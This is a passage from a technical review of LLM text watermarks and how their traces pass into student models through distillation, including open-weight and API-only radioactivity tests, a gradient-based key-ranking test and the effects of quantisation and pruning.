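*WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence that student models write visibly marked text. Its watermark is trained into the model rather than added by the sampler. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token through a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. The scheme trains three secretly chosen experts to favour the tokens on a green list, so the watermark remains even if someone steals the weights and runs them with an ordinary sampler.

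To test inheritance, te Lintelo and colleagues had two watermarked models, OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, each continue 40,000 web passages by 512 tokens. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has no experts, on each set of about 20 million tokens. They set the detection threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate.

| Share of texts flagged | OLMoE as teacher | DeepSeek as teacher |
|---|---|---|
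| Teacher's own text | 95.3% | 91.6% |
| Student's text | 79.2% | 81.1% |
| Text from a student of the unmarked teacher | 1.4% | 1.3% |

These percentages refer to single texts, whereas Chang and colleagues combined many answers to judge each student. Ordinary fine-tuning thus carried a preference for certain words into a model with a different design and vocabulary, strongly enough to show in most of its output. The same should hold for watermarks that act during sampling, because in either case the student trains only on text, which doesn't include how the preference was introduced.

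The detection rates do not apply to most sampling schemes. This watermark uses one fixed green list, so every marked token in the training set reinforces the same preference. The most similar sampling scheme is Unigram (KGW with a window of zero), which Gu and colleagues' student models also learned almost completely. Under a scheme with a three-token window, the student would have needed to learn a separate set of preferences for each window from the same 20 million tokens.

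The experiment also doesn't show whether the students learned to favour green tokens everywhere or only at positions where the teacher's router selects one of the three experts. The detector runs the suspect text through the watermarked teacher and scores only those positions, which make up a little over a third of the teacher's own text, so a student that had learned either preference would pass the test.

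## Testing a model whose weights are open

A watermark's trace in a student model is often too weak to detect in text the student generates. When the student's weights are public, the teacher's owner can instead run watermarked text through the student and check which token it predicts at each position. Sander and colleagues designed this test in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*.

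### Four cases and two definitions

Sander and colleagues found that with a watermark, Alice can test a model in all four combinations of model access and records, while membership inference works in only one.

| | Alice has records (supervised) | Alice has none (unsupervised) |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | watermark test, membership inference | watermark test |
| API only | watermark test | watermark test |

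Two proportions determine how hard it is for Alice to tell whether Bob trained on her watermarked model's output. The marked share is the fraction of Bob's fine-tuning data that came from her model. The degree of supervision is the fraction of Alice's records that Bob used for training. Suppose Alice has 200,000 answers on file for Bob's account, and he trained on 5,000 of them along with 95,000 answers from elsewhere. The marked share is then 5% and the degree of supervision 2.5%. If Bob used other people's accounts, Alice has to search the answers her model gave to all users, and the degree of supervision is practically zero.

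Sander and colleagues call a dataset α-radioactive if a given test can reject, with a p-value below α, the hypothesis that Bob did not train on it. They call a model α-radioactive if the test can reject, at the same threshold, the hypothesis that Bob trained on none of the model's outputs. Both definitions depend on the test, so the same data can be radioactive when the weights are open but not when Alice has only API access.

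Alice may not know what kind of output Bob took, so she can test several kinds and combine the p-values by Fisher's method. She adds up their natural logarithms, multiplies the sum by −2 and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution that has two degrees of freedom per test. In the multilingual experiment, the four non-English languages gave p-values of 10⁻⁷·⁸, 10⁻⁵·⁷, 10⁻⁴·⁰ and 10⁻²·¹. If the tests are independent, these combine to about 10⁻¹⁵.

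When Alice uses one key for everything, the test cannot fully meet the definition for a dataset, because all her marked text carries the same preferences. A low p-value on one dataset may mean that Bob trained on a different one. The unsupervised test relies on these shared preferences to get low p-values from text that Bob never saw.

### Predictions on marked text

For a KGW watermark, the open-weight test goes as follows:

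1. Alice takes text that her model wrote with the watermark. In the supervised case she uses her records of Bob's account. Otherwise she generates new text of the kind she thinks he used, such as English dialogues.
2. She runs the text through Bob's model and notes the most probable next token at every position, whatever the text's actual next token is.
3. She hashes the last k tokens of the text at that position with her key and checks whether the predicted token is green.
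4. She skips the position if the same window has already appeared earlier in the text that the model can see. She also skips it if she has already counted the same combination of window and predicted token.
5. She counts the green predictions and computes the p-value from the binomial distribution.

Suppose the marked text is "So long and thanks for your help", and "your" is the only likely word on the green list after "thanks for". A model not trained on watermarked text predicts "all", which is red and scores 0, while a model that learned the watermark thoroughly might predict "your", which scores 1. Either way, the model makes its next prediction after "your", the word in the text, so it keeps following the marked passage even when its own prediction differs.

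The test counts only the top prediction, so training affects the result only if it changes which token ranks first. In the example, "your" starts at a probability of 0.15 and "all" at 0.44, so a slight increase for "your" leaves "all" in first place. The same increase could change the top prediction where two tokens have nearly equal probabilities.

With Gumbel-max, Alice looks up each predicted token's R value instead of its colour and sums −ln(1 − R), as she would for a text.

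This procedure uses Bob's model far more efficiently than letting it write freely, because the marked text contains many windows that Alice's model tends to produce, in the kind of context where Bob's model would have learned them. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) gives a second reason not to run the ordinary text test on the output of Bob's model. The trace there is so diluted that Alice would need about a million tokens, and at that length the ordinary test's p-values are no longer reliable. Reading the marked text also takes little compute; Sander and colleagues ran a million tokens through a 7-billion-parameter model in about two hours on one GPU.

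### Why an innocent model scores at chance

The text that Alice feeds to Bob's model depends on her key, so an innocent model's predictions could also depend on the key. They are independent of it if she scores each window only where it first appears in the text.

The green list for "thanks for" affects only the choice of the token right after those words. When they first appear in a text, the model's only input is text that didn't depend on that list. If the model never trained on watermarked text, its prediction is therefore independent of the list, and with an ideal hash function the predicted token is green with probability gamma.

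This fails when a window appears a second time. Sander and colleagues give the example of a text that contains "The weather is nice" twice, where "nice" is green after "weather is". Alice's model may have written "nice" the first time because it was green. At the second "The weather is", any competent model will predict "nice" because it can copy the word from the previous sentence, so the green prediction comes from Alice's text and not from the model's training.

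As when testing a text, the test counts each combination of window and predicted token only once, so repeated phrases don't add duplicate counts. With both rules, the predictions act as independent draws, and the number of green ones follows a binomial distribution.

Sander and colleagues checked whether their test gave valid p-values on a student fine-tuned on unmarked instructions. Valid p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. When they counted each combination of window and next token only once, which is enough for testing a text, the average was 0.053. When they also skipped windows already in the model's context, the average rose to 0.46, with about the expected spread.

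A larger check used both KGW and Gumbel-max, with windows of one to four tokens, in 24 runs of more than 1.5 million tokens each. The p-values again averaged slightly under 0.5, perhaps because sequences shorter than the window still repeat. But all the runs used the same innocent student and key, and 24 runs are too few to confirm that a p-value of 10⁻⁵ turns up only once in 100,000 tests. Alice has to rely on the theoretical argument and the quality of her hash function for that.

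She could instead compare the score of Bob's model with the scores of models that did not train on the marked data. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) builds its null distribution from such scores, in a setting where several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. This method doesn't need a formula for chance scores, but it needs many models. If none of 99 comparison models scores as high as Bob's, the p-value is about 0.01. Reaching 10⁻⁵ would take around 100,000 models.

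### A small excess over many predictions

Suppose Bob's model predicts a green token 25.5% of the time, where chance would give 25%. The table shows how the evidence grows with the number of scored predictions.

| Predictions | Green by chance | Green at 25.5% | Standard deviation | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 51 | 6.1 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 2,550 | 43 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
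| 225,000 | 56,250 | 57,375 | 205 | 5.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 255,000 | 433 | 11.5 | about 10⁻³⁰ |

One extra green token in 200 could easily be chance, but the same rate over 225,000 tokens gives 1,125 extra, which would be very hard to explain by chance. Even strongly marked students don't have high green rates. Sander and colleagues trained a student entirely on marked text and got a p-value of about 10⁻³² from 10,000 predictions, which corresponds to a green rate of only about 30%.

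In practice, Sander and colleagues found that p-values level off after a certain number of tokens, probably because a growing corpus adds fewer common windows that Alice hasn't already counted.

When a test counts many tokens, even a small error in the assumed green rate can also produce a false positive. Fernandez and colleagues point out that a fixed key may favour common phrases by chance, so that unmarked text is 50.5% green instead of 50%. Over 225,000 tokens, that gives a z of 4.7 and a p-value of about 10⁻⁶, even though the text has no watermark. To avoid such keys, they tried 50 candidates on unmarked text and kept the one whose p-values were most evenly spread. They then compared its false-positive rates with the theoretical rates on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents.

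Counting each combination only once across the whole corpus prevents the worst of this problem in the open-weight test, because a common phrase then contributes only one token. But if Alice's key happens to favour phrases often produced by a model that wasn't trained on her watermarked text, it will tend to favour that model again when she repeats the test on new text, since many of the same phrases recur. A second low p-value under the same key is therefore weaker confirmation than one from an independent test.

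### The instruction-tuning experiment

The main experiment imitates a developer who trains a chat model on answers from another company's model. It uses the 100,000 instruction pairs from the tests of training settings. To produce them, Sander and colleagues showed Llama-2-chat-7B an instruction and three examples of tasks with answers, asked it to write 20 more, and removed unfinished answers and near-duplicates. The KGW watermark (gamma 0.25, delta 3, two-token window) was strong enough that a passage of about 100 tokens gave a p-value of 10⁻⁶.

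They then made six training sets of equal size, in which 0%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the pairs carried the watermark. The same teacher wrote the rest without it. They fine-tuned Llama-1-7B on each set for three passes, adjusting all the weights. They chose Llama 1 because its original training data differed from Llama 2's, so a shared starting point couldn't explain similarities between teacher and student.

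Bob would have had little reason to suspect that the training data was marked. The average score on four benchmarks stayed between 15.5% and 15.9% regardless of how much of the data was marked. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, showed no clear trend. The students scored 33.6% with no marked data, 35.0% with half of it marked and 31.0% with all of it marked.

The unsupervised test scored 225,000 predictions on new text. Its p-value was below 10⁻⁵ when 5% of the training data was watermarked, and about 10⁻¹⁵ when 10% was. In the supervised test, the p-value was below 10⁻³⁰ when only 1% of the training data, about 140,000 tokens, was watermarked. If Alice could count a prediction at every one of those tokens, a green rate of about 26.3% would produce a p-value that low.

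The supervised test does so much better because Bob's model trained on every window in the text, in the same context in which it appears here. The model has partly memorised these passages, including their green tokens. New text shares only some of its windows with the training data.

Most real cases would lie between the two, with Alice holding far more text than Bob used. Sander and colleagues simulated this, with a marked share of 5%, by mixing the marked training data with new marked text.

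| Degree of supervision | Average log₁₀ p |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | −5.8 |
| 1% | −6.5 |
| 5% | −16.0 |
| 10% | below −30 |

When Bob had used 1% or less of the answers in the records, the records were little more useful than new text. They became valuable for the test once he had used at least 5% of the answers.

The student trained without watermarked text is a control. It also learned entirely from Alice's model, but its p-values were random. The test therefore detects the watermark rather than copying itself, so Alice can't use it for text her model wrote before she turned the watermark on.

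The unmarked answers also made detection harder. When Sander and colleagues replaced them with instructions and answers written by people, keeping the marked share at 10%, the average p-value fell from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻³². They suspect that human text shares fewer word sequences with the marked data. Unmarked answers from the same teacher would often contain the same windows followed by the teacher's usual choices, which would partly weaken what the model learned from the marked ones. With all the data marked, the size of the teacher made almost no difference, and average p-values were between 10⁻³¹ and 10⁻³³ for teachers of 7, 13 and 65 billion parameters.

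These results are less certain than such small p-values suggest. For each setting, Sander and colleagues trained one student and usually tested it on ten different chunks of text, so their reported spread doesn't include variation between training runs. They also average the logarithms of the p-values, and an average of −5 doesn't guarantee a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. At a degree of supervision of 0.1%, the standard deviation was 1.8, so some chunks probably gave p-values above 10⁻⁵. The 5% threshold isn't general either, since Sander and colleagues say it depends on the watermark and the fine-tuning method.

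### What membership inference can do instead

Alice does not need a watermark if she has both Bob's weights and her records of his account. She can check whether his model's loss is lower on the text in those records than on new text from the same teacher.

Sander and colleagues tried this with passages of up to 256 tokens. Because simple passages have a low loss under any model, the researchers adjusted each loss for how far a standard compression program could shrink the passage. They then compared the losses on Alice's records with those on the new text using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The null hypothesis is that both sets of losses have the same distribution.

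When Bob had trained on everything in the records, membership inference could reach p-values as low as 10⁻³⁰, about as strong as the supervised watermark test. As the records included more answers that Bob had not used, the two distributions became more alike. Membership inference stopped working below a degree of supervision of about 2%, while the watermark test still gave an average p-value of about 10⁻⁶ at 0.1%. Without any of the training text, membership inference gives random results because there is no particular passage whose loss should be low. The watermark test can still work because new passages share windows with the training text.

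Membership inference also needs comparison text that Bob's model was not trained on but that is otherwise like the records. If Alice has updated her own model since generating the recorded text, her new text may be easier or harder to predict for that reason alone. The watermark test avoids this problem because the key supplies the comparison. But of the two methods, Alice can use only membership inference for output she never marked.

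### Reasoning traces

In *TextSeal*, Sander and colleagues applied the open-weight test to the students that had learned maths from a DeepSeek reasoning model. They trained the students on 5,000 problems from a public collection, leaving out those the student could already solve. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, rose from 64.5% to between 75% and 80%. The student trained on unwatermarked text reached 75.5%, and none of the three watermarks clearly reduced accuracy.

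All three watermarks passed the test, with p-values below 10⁻¹³, but the test used the solutions the student had trained on. This is the most favourable form of the supervised case, in which Alice knows both what her model wrote for Bob and which solutions he kept after filtering. If she had only the full set of 5,000, the degree of supervision would still be 40% to 48%, far above the level at which records become useful. The experiment is good evidence that a company could confirm a suspicion about a known account, but it doesn't establish that new solutions from the same teacher would reveal the training. *Watermark Basins* counted favoured tokens in students' own answers, without using the training data, but this rarely worked at this window length.

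### When the marked text favours a guilty verdict

The argument that an innocent model scores at chance assumes that a window's green list affects only the text after it. Fernandez and colleagues found that WaterMax, a scheme Giboulot and Furon proposed in 2024, violates this assumption. WaterMax generates several ordinary drafts of each short chunk of text and keeps the one with the most green tokens.

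Suppose one draft contains "thanks for" and another "thanks to", and the natural next word is green after "thanks for" but red after "thanks to". WaterMax is more likely to keep the first draft, so the text it keeps has many windows whose natural continuation is green. Even a model that was not trained on this text will then pick green tokens at a rate above gamma when it predicts those continuations. Skipping repeated windows doesn't help, because the bias is present the first time each window appears. Ordinary KGW sampling doesn't select windows this way, because it has already written "thanks for" before it checks which next words are green.

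Fernandez and colleagues confirmed this by rewriting 300 excerpts from Dickens, about 100,000 watermarked tokens, with each method and running the test without training any model on the rewrites. Ordinary green-list sampling gave a p-value of 0.93 and beam search gave 0.76, but WaterMax gave a false positive, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶.

This doesn't undermine the original experiment, which used ordinary KGW sampling. Gumbel-max, SynthID-Text and TextSeal also satisfy the assumption, because they choose one token at a time. It is less clear whether beam search does, because it drops continuations that the watermarked model rates as less probable, so a green list can influence which earlier words are kept. Any resulting bias was too small to detect in 100,000 tokens, but a test on a million could detect a bias about a third the size of the smallest one detectable in 100,000.

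Filtering finished text could introduce a similar bias under any scheme. *TextSeal* kept only solutions with correct answers, apart from a few whose answers the checker couldn't read. A solution is more likely to be correct if the key favours sensible tokens, which a model never trained on the marked text would also predict. The effect is probably slight, since few single tokens decide whether an answer is correct, but even a slight bias could matter because the average score behind the Gumbel-max result is less than 1% above chance. Sander and colleagues report no p-value for the student in their unmarked control. Feeding the same marked solutions to that student, or to Qwen2.5-3B before any distillation, would measure the bias directly.

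## Testing a model through its API

If Bob offers his model only through an API, Alice can't choose the text on which it makes its predictions. She can only send prompts and score the answers, and the model will have learned her watermark from few of the windows in those answers. Sander and colleagues therefore score only tokens that follow windows Bob's model probably saw in training. A newer test by Chang and colleagues measures how the answers would change another model's weights if that model trained on them, instead of scoring tokens.

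### Counting tokens after likely windows

For a KGW watermark, the token test of Sander and colleagues goes as follows:

1. Alice makes a list of windows. In the supervised case, these are all the windows in her records of Bob's account. Otherwise she generates new watermarked text of the kind she thinks he used and lists the windows in that.
2. She sends prompts to Bob's model and collects the answers.
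3. She skips every token whose window is not on her list, and every token whose window appears in the prompt.
4. She counts each remaining combination of window and token once and computes the p-value from the binomial distribution.

Alice's prompts may carry the watermark, so the rule about prompts prevents the same copying problem as in the open-weight test. When Sander and colleagues left this rule out, a student that had never trained on marked text got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰. With the rule, its average was 0.42, close to the expected 0.5.

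They ran the test on the student models from the instruction-tuning experiment, which had been trained on data with different shares of watermarked text. Each test took about 10,000 queries and produced about 1.5 million tokens, of which 600,000 remained after filtering. With a quarter of the vocabulary green, the expected number of green tokens by chance is 150,000, with a standard deviation of 335. An excess of 1,430 green tokens, or 25.24% green instead of 25%, is enough for a p-value of 10⁻⁵.

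In the supervised case, Alice can ask Bob's model the same questions that appeared in its training data, and it tends to reproduce the marked answers it memorised. The p-value was below 10⁻¹⁰ even when only 1% of the training data was marked. This result comes from a single run, because 1% of the data yields only about 75,000 tokens. Without the window list, the same answers gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻¹².

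In the unsupervised case, the marked share had to be about 10% before the average p-value fell below 10⁻⁵, compared with 5% in the open-weight test. Even at 10%, the p-value over ten runs with unmarked prompts averaged 10⁻⁵·² on the logarithmic scale but was 10⁻²·⁴, or 0.004, in the weakest run. Results were modestly weaker without the window list, with an average of 10⁻⁴·⁷ and a weakest run of 10⁻¹·⁹. The open-weight test also needed far less text. After 250,000 tokens at the same marked share, its p-value was 10⁻¹², compared with 10⁻³ for the API-only test.

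Xu and colleagues also count green tokens in the student's answers, but they use Hoeffding's inequality to get an upper bound on the p-value instead of computing it exactly. For the excess of 1,430 tokens described above, the bound is about 0.001, a hundred times higher than the binomial p-value. Using the bound protects against false accusations but makes a weak trace harder to prove.

The watermark can also carry a message. Sander and colleagues repeated the supervised test with a variant of KGW that encodes a string of 8, 16 or 32 bits, and recovered bits of the message from the student's answers. Accuracy rose with the share of training data that was watermarked and fell with the length of the message. If Alice gave each customer a different string, she might be able to tell from a student's answers whose account the training data came from.

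### Two directions in the weights

Chang and colleagues trained two students from the same base model to find out what a watermark does to a student's weights. One student trained on watermarked maths solutions and the other on unmarked solutions from the same teacher. The changes training makes to all of a student's weights form a vector. The unmarked student's vector gives the "task direction", since that student learned the task but not the watermark.

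The marked student also moves mostly in the task direction. Chang and colleagues subtracted that part of its change and called the remainder the watermark direction:

d_wm = d_marked − (d_marked · d_task / |d_task|²) · d_task

Here d_marked and d_task are the two students' changes, and the dot is the inner product. The remainder is at right angles to the task direction.

They then moved the marked student's weights in small steps along each direction and ran the open-weight test at every point. A few steps along the watermark direction erased the trace, while much larger steps along the task direction left it detectable. They call the region where the trace remains detectable a watermark basin. Its shape suggests that ordinary further training, which mostly moves a model along task directions, might leave the trace in place.

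This map comes from one student and one key, and the remainder contains more than the watermark. The two sets of solutions also differ in wording by chance, so even two students trained on separate sets of unmarked solutions would end up with slightly different weights. The evidence that the method isolates the key comes from the detection test, which compares many keys.

### Turning answers into gradients

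Alice can't compute these directions for Bob's model without its weights, but she can compute how training on its answers would change a model of her own, called the probe. For any text, the gradient is the direction in which a training step would move the probe's weights to make that text more probable.

Suppose Alice's key makes her model favour "the" after "thanks for". A gradient computed from her model's text then pushes towards "the" in that position. If Bob's model inherited some of this preference, its answers contain "thanks for the" slightly too often, and their gradient pushes more weakly in the same direction. A different key might make a model favour "your", which would produce a different push. One phrase is very weak evidence, but the gradients combine such pushes from about a million tokens.

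The full procedure has five steps:

1. Alice collects answers from Bob's model to 1,900 prompts, takes the first 512 tokens of each, and averages their gradients.
2. She has her own model answer 512 other prompts under her real key, then under each of 999 decoy keys that she has never used. She averages the gradients for each key.
3. She compresses every average to 8,192 numbers with the same random projection, which roughly preserves the angles between them.
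4. She removes the directions that gradients from unrelated models have in common.
5. She computes the cosine similarity between the gradient of Bob's answers and that of each key, and ranks the 1,000 keys.

Without the fourth step, every key would look similar to Bob's model, because all the texts are English maths solutions in a similar format. Chang and colleagues identified the shared directions by collecting answers from 43 public models at three temperatures and applying principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Removing the top 100 directions raised the share of students detected from 70% to 92%, with a one-token window and a nominal false-positive rate of 5%.

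The probe was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with an adapter, a set of small additional matrices, that they had trained on about 450 unmarked solutions from the teacher. With a three-token window and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, detection fell from 89% to 33% when they used an untrained adapter instead. Llama probes still detected 67% to 72% of the Qwen students, even though Llama is a different model family and splits text into different tokens.

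The gradient test requires only text that the teacher generated under each key, not a scoring function for the watermark. Predictable tokens have little effect on the result, because training the probe on a token it already predicts with high probability barely changes its weights. This resembles the entropy weighting in TextSeal's detector and may explain part of the test's advantage over a plain token count.

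### Why a ranking controls false positives

Alice's p-value is the real key's rank divided by the number of keys:

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the real key) / 1,000

The null hypothesis is that the answers from Bob's model contain no information about Alice's key. If so, nothing distinguishes her key from the decoys, because the same generator produced all 1,000 keys, her model answered the same prompts under each, and every later calculation was the same for all of them. The real key is therefore equally likely to have any rank, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

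This argument holds for any distribution of similarity scores, so the scores don't have to follow a normal curve and the tokens don't have to be independent. It also holds for a student trained on Alice's unmarked output. Such a student may write much like her model, but it should resemble the text under all 1,000 keys equally. When Chang and colleagues trained 50 students on unmarked solutions from the same teacher, the test flagged none of them, even at a false-positive rate of 5%.

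The guarantee holds on average over possible keys, but Alice has only one. Chang and colleagues treated each of their 1,000 keys as the real one and tested it against the answers from the 43 public models. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, the median key had an actual rate of 4.3%, but one key in ten had 9.9% or more, and the worst keys reached 23% to 26%. Some of this spread is chance, since they had only 129 sets of answers, but they estimate that chance alone would rarely take the worst key above 13.5%. Alice should check her own key on innocent models before she accuses anyone. To verify a rate of 0.1% for a single key, she would need more than 129 sets of answers.

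The number of decoys also limits how small the p-value can be. With 999 decoys, it can't fall below 0.001, even if the real key scores far higher than every decoy. Each key took about 27 minutes on one GPU, or 450 GPU-hours for all 1,000 keys. A p-value of 10⁻⁵ would take 100,000 keys and about 45,000 GPU-hours, although Alice could reuse the results for every model she tests. The token test can reach such p-values without decoys, but it relies on the theoretical distribution of its score.

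### Results on 1,200 students

For the main comparison, Chang and colleagues used the DeepSeek teacher with the TextSeal watermark. For each window length, they trained 50 student models of each of 24 designs, from 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters, on 1,900 watermarked maths solutions. They ran both tests on the same answers. The table shows the share of students detected.

| False-positive rate | Window 1: gradient test | Window 1: token test | Window 2: gradient test | Window 2: token test | Window 3: gradient test | Window 3: token test |
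|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 71% | 86% | 52% | 80% | 20% |
| 1% | 86% | 52% | 78% | 29% | 65% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 79% | 29% | 66% | 12% | 45% | 1.3% |

At the strictest threshold, a student counts as detected only if the real key beats all 999 decoys.

Chang and colleagues conclude that the gradient test mostly misses students that failed to learn maths, so a developer could avoid detection only by giving up the benefit of distillation. The smallest students support this conclusion, since they solved almost no GSM8K problems and were the hardest to detect. But one 8-billion-parameter Qwen base model solved 87% of the problems after training with a three-token watermark, and the test detected only 24% of its students at the 0.1% rate. These accuracy figures include what a student could already do, so they don't measure how much it learned from the teacher.

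The token test sometimes did better than the gradient test. With a one-token window, it detected 88% of the students based on Gemma-2-2B at the 0.1% rate, compared with 7% for the gradient test. Alice could run both tests on the same answers, provided she corrected for having two chances to find a match.

Results also varied with the teacher. With a three-token window, the gradient test detected 88% of the students of the DeepSeek model at the 0.1% rate, 91% for QwQ-32B, 100% for Llama-3.1-8B and only 30% for gpt-oss-120B. (All of these students were 3-billion-parameter Qwen models.)

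### Temperature, scheme and subject

With a three-token window and a false-positive rate of 1%, the gradient test detected 99% of students when the teacher generated text at a temperature of 1, 93% at 0.7 and 51% at 0.5. The token test's detection rate fell from 9% to 2% over the same range. With a one-token window, the gradient test detected every student at all three temperatures, while the token test's rate fell from 43% to 7%. Bob could therefore usually evade the token test by requesting text at a lower temperature, if Alice's API lets him choose it.

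Chang and colleagues also replaced TextSeal with other schemes, training 50 students for each combination of scheme and window size. They ran KGW with a gamma of 0.5 and a delta of 2. The table shows the percentage of students detected with windows of one, two and three tokens, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The last column gives results for a version of the token test that gives more weight to positions where the teacher had high entropy.

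| Scheme | Gradient test | Token test | Token test, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 100 / 98 / 100 | 44 / 32 / 10 | 88 / 54 / 18 |
| TextSeal | 100 / 100 / 98 | 44 / 30 / 8 | 88 / 54 / 24 |
| SynthID-Text | 100 / 100 / 96 | 38 / 16 / 8 | 68 / 38 / 22 |
| KGW | 100 / 86 / 68 | 26 / 20 / 2 | 46 / 32 / 10 |

KGW was the hardest to detect with either test, although it is the only one of the four that changes the average distribution. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that a student can learn more from Gumbel-max under a single key than from KGW. The weighted token test did about twice as well as the plain one in many cases, so the main comparison, which uses the plain test, understates how well the older approach can work.

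Alice also has to guess what subject Bob's training data covered. Chang and colleagues used prompts from five sources to test 100 student models trained on OpenR1-Math, a collection of maths problems, again at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Source of prompts | Gradient test | Token test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math, new problems | 100 / 92 / 83 | 49 / 24 / 12 |
| MATH, another set of maths problems | 74 / 48 / 38 | 49 / 28 / 7 |
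| GSM8K, grade-school problems | 14 / 7 / 10 | 13 / 9 / 3 |
| Code | 5 / 1 / 4 | 19 / 11 / 2 |
| Chat | 1 / 0 / 1 | 4 / 4 / 4 |

The gradient test worked well only on problems from the collection the students had trained on, and lost most of its power on easier maths. On code, the gradient test was close to chance, but the token test with a one-token window still detected 19% of students. A negative result in one subject therefore doesn't rule out that a model was trained on watermarked text.

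The system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question, also made a difference. In the main comparison, the examiner used the system prompt that the students had trained with, which Alice might not know. In the test with new OpenR1-Math problems, the students received a different prompt. At the 0.1% rate and a three-token window, the gradient test detected 45% of these students, compared with 88% in the temperature experiment, where the system prompt matched.

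The share of solutions that were marked mattered even more. With a three-token window and the total fixed at 1,900 solutions, the gradient test did no better than chance when 10% or less were marked, and detected more than 90% of students once 75% were. The token test detected at most 2% of students at any share. The size of the students' adapters, which is set by their rank, also had a large effect. The gradient test detected 16% of students at rank 16 and all of them at rank 512.

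### Why the token test looks so different in the two papers

The token test gave strong evidence in the instruction-tuning experiment when only a tenth of the data was watermarked, but it missed most student models in the maths experiments even when all the data was watermarked. The set-ups differ in almost every respect.

| | Instruction experiment | Maths experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | KGW, gamma 0.25, delta 3 | TextSeal; KGW with gamma 0.5, delta 2 |
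| Window | 2 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Training data | 14 million tokens, 0% to 100% marked | about 4 million tokens, usually all marked |
| Weights trained | all | adapter of rank 512 |
| Text from the student | 1.5 million tokens, 600,000 after filtering | about 1 million tokens before filtering |
| Reported result | average p-value for one student | share of many students past a threshold |

The 4 million tokens are an estimate. In *TextSeal*, Sander and colleagues trained the same kind of student on 1,991 solutions totalling about 15 million characters, and a token of maths text is typically three or four characters.

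The results differ partly because the papers report them differently. Unlike an average p-value, a detection rate counts a student just short of the threshold as a complete miss. But the trace was also much weaker in the maths students. With KGW and a two-token window, the token test detected 40% of them at a false-positive rate of 5%, so the typical student scored about 1.4 standard deviations above chance. In the earlier Wikipedia experiment, where all the training text was marked, a student with the same window length scored about 6.4 standard deviations above chance on only 30,000 tokens. If at least 150,000 of the maths students' tokens passed the filter, their trace per token was at least ten times weaker.

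Several differences could contribute to this:

- **Watermark strength.** When the green mass equals gamma, a delta of 3 with a gamma of 0.25 raises the expected score by 1.43 standard deviations per token. A delta of 2 with a gamma of 0.5 raises it by only 0.76.
- **Data volume.** The Wikipedia student trained on about 16 million marked tokens, roughly four times as many as the maths students.
- **Training method.** In the instruction experiment, Q-LoRA left a much weaker trace than training all the weights. Chang and colleagues used a large adapter, so their loss was probably smaller.
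- **Predictable text.** Maths solutions contain many forced tokens, and the improvement from entropy weighting suggests that these diluted the count.

The three-token window explains much of the low 1.3% detection rate. The trace also almost disappeared from Sander and colleagues' own KGW student when the window was four tokens long, so in both papers the token test becomes weak as the window grows.

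Chang and colleagues found that the token test's detection rate peaked at about 500,000 tokens and then fell, so collecting more text would not have helped. As in the open-weight test, the common windows run out early, and later tokens mostly add random variation. The gradient test kept improving up to 10 million tokens.

The token test can still work with a three-token window when the student repeats itself. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 64% of the students of Llama-3.1-8B but only 2% of the students of gpt-oss-120B. Repeats made up 92% of the two-word sequences in the Llama students' answers and 65% in the gpt-oss students' answers. Both groups trained for eight passes instead of the usual three, so the number of passes can't explain the difference between them, though it may have helped the Llama students outscore the DeepSeek model's students.

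Nobody has varied these factors one at a time between the two set-ups, so their relative importance is uncertain. Chang and colleagues haven't tried the gradient test on students trained on a large, varied set of instructions, and its failure at a marked share of 10% doesn't settle how it would perform there. In the maths experiments, 10% meant 190 solutions, or about 400,000 tokens with a three-token window, while in the instruction experiment it meant 1.4 million tokens with a two-token window. The token test's result on a single student is still the best API-only evidence for the case where a developer mixes a little of Alice's output into a large dataset.

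## What later training and compression do to the inherited signal

The studies so far tested students straight after distillation. Before releasing a model, developers often compress it to run on cheaper hardware, merge it with other models, or train it further on new data. Each of these steps changes the weights and could weaken the trace of the watermark.

### Compression

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero. Developers use both because they leave a model's predictions nearly unchanged, so a slight preference for certain tokens should survive.

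For each window length, Chang and colleagues compressed 100 student models, had them write new answers, and repeated the gradient test. The students were 3-billion-parameter Qwen models trained on maths solutions with the TextSeal watermark. The table shows the percentage of students detected at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and their average accuracy on GSM8K, which varied a little with the window length.

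| Compression | GSM8K accuracy | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 | 100 | 99 | 80 |
| 8-bit | 70.0–72.2 | 100 | 99 | 85 |
| 10% pruned | 76.2–77.3 | 100 | 98 | 77 |
| 20% pruned | 57.6–61.2 | 100 | 82 | 49 |
| 4-bit, NF4 format | 41.2–55.8 | 99 | 76 | 40 |
| 4-bit, evenly spaced values | 45.4–50.8 | 31 | 12 | 10 |
| 30% pruned | 28.9–39.6 | 36 | 12 | 7 |

8-bit quantisation and 10% pruning made almost no difference to detection. Heavier compression weakened detection, especially with longer windows, but it also lowered the students' accuracy by at least nine percentage points.

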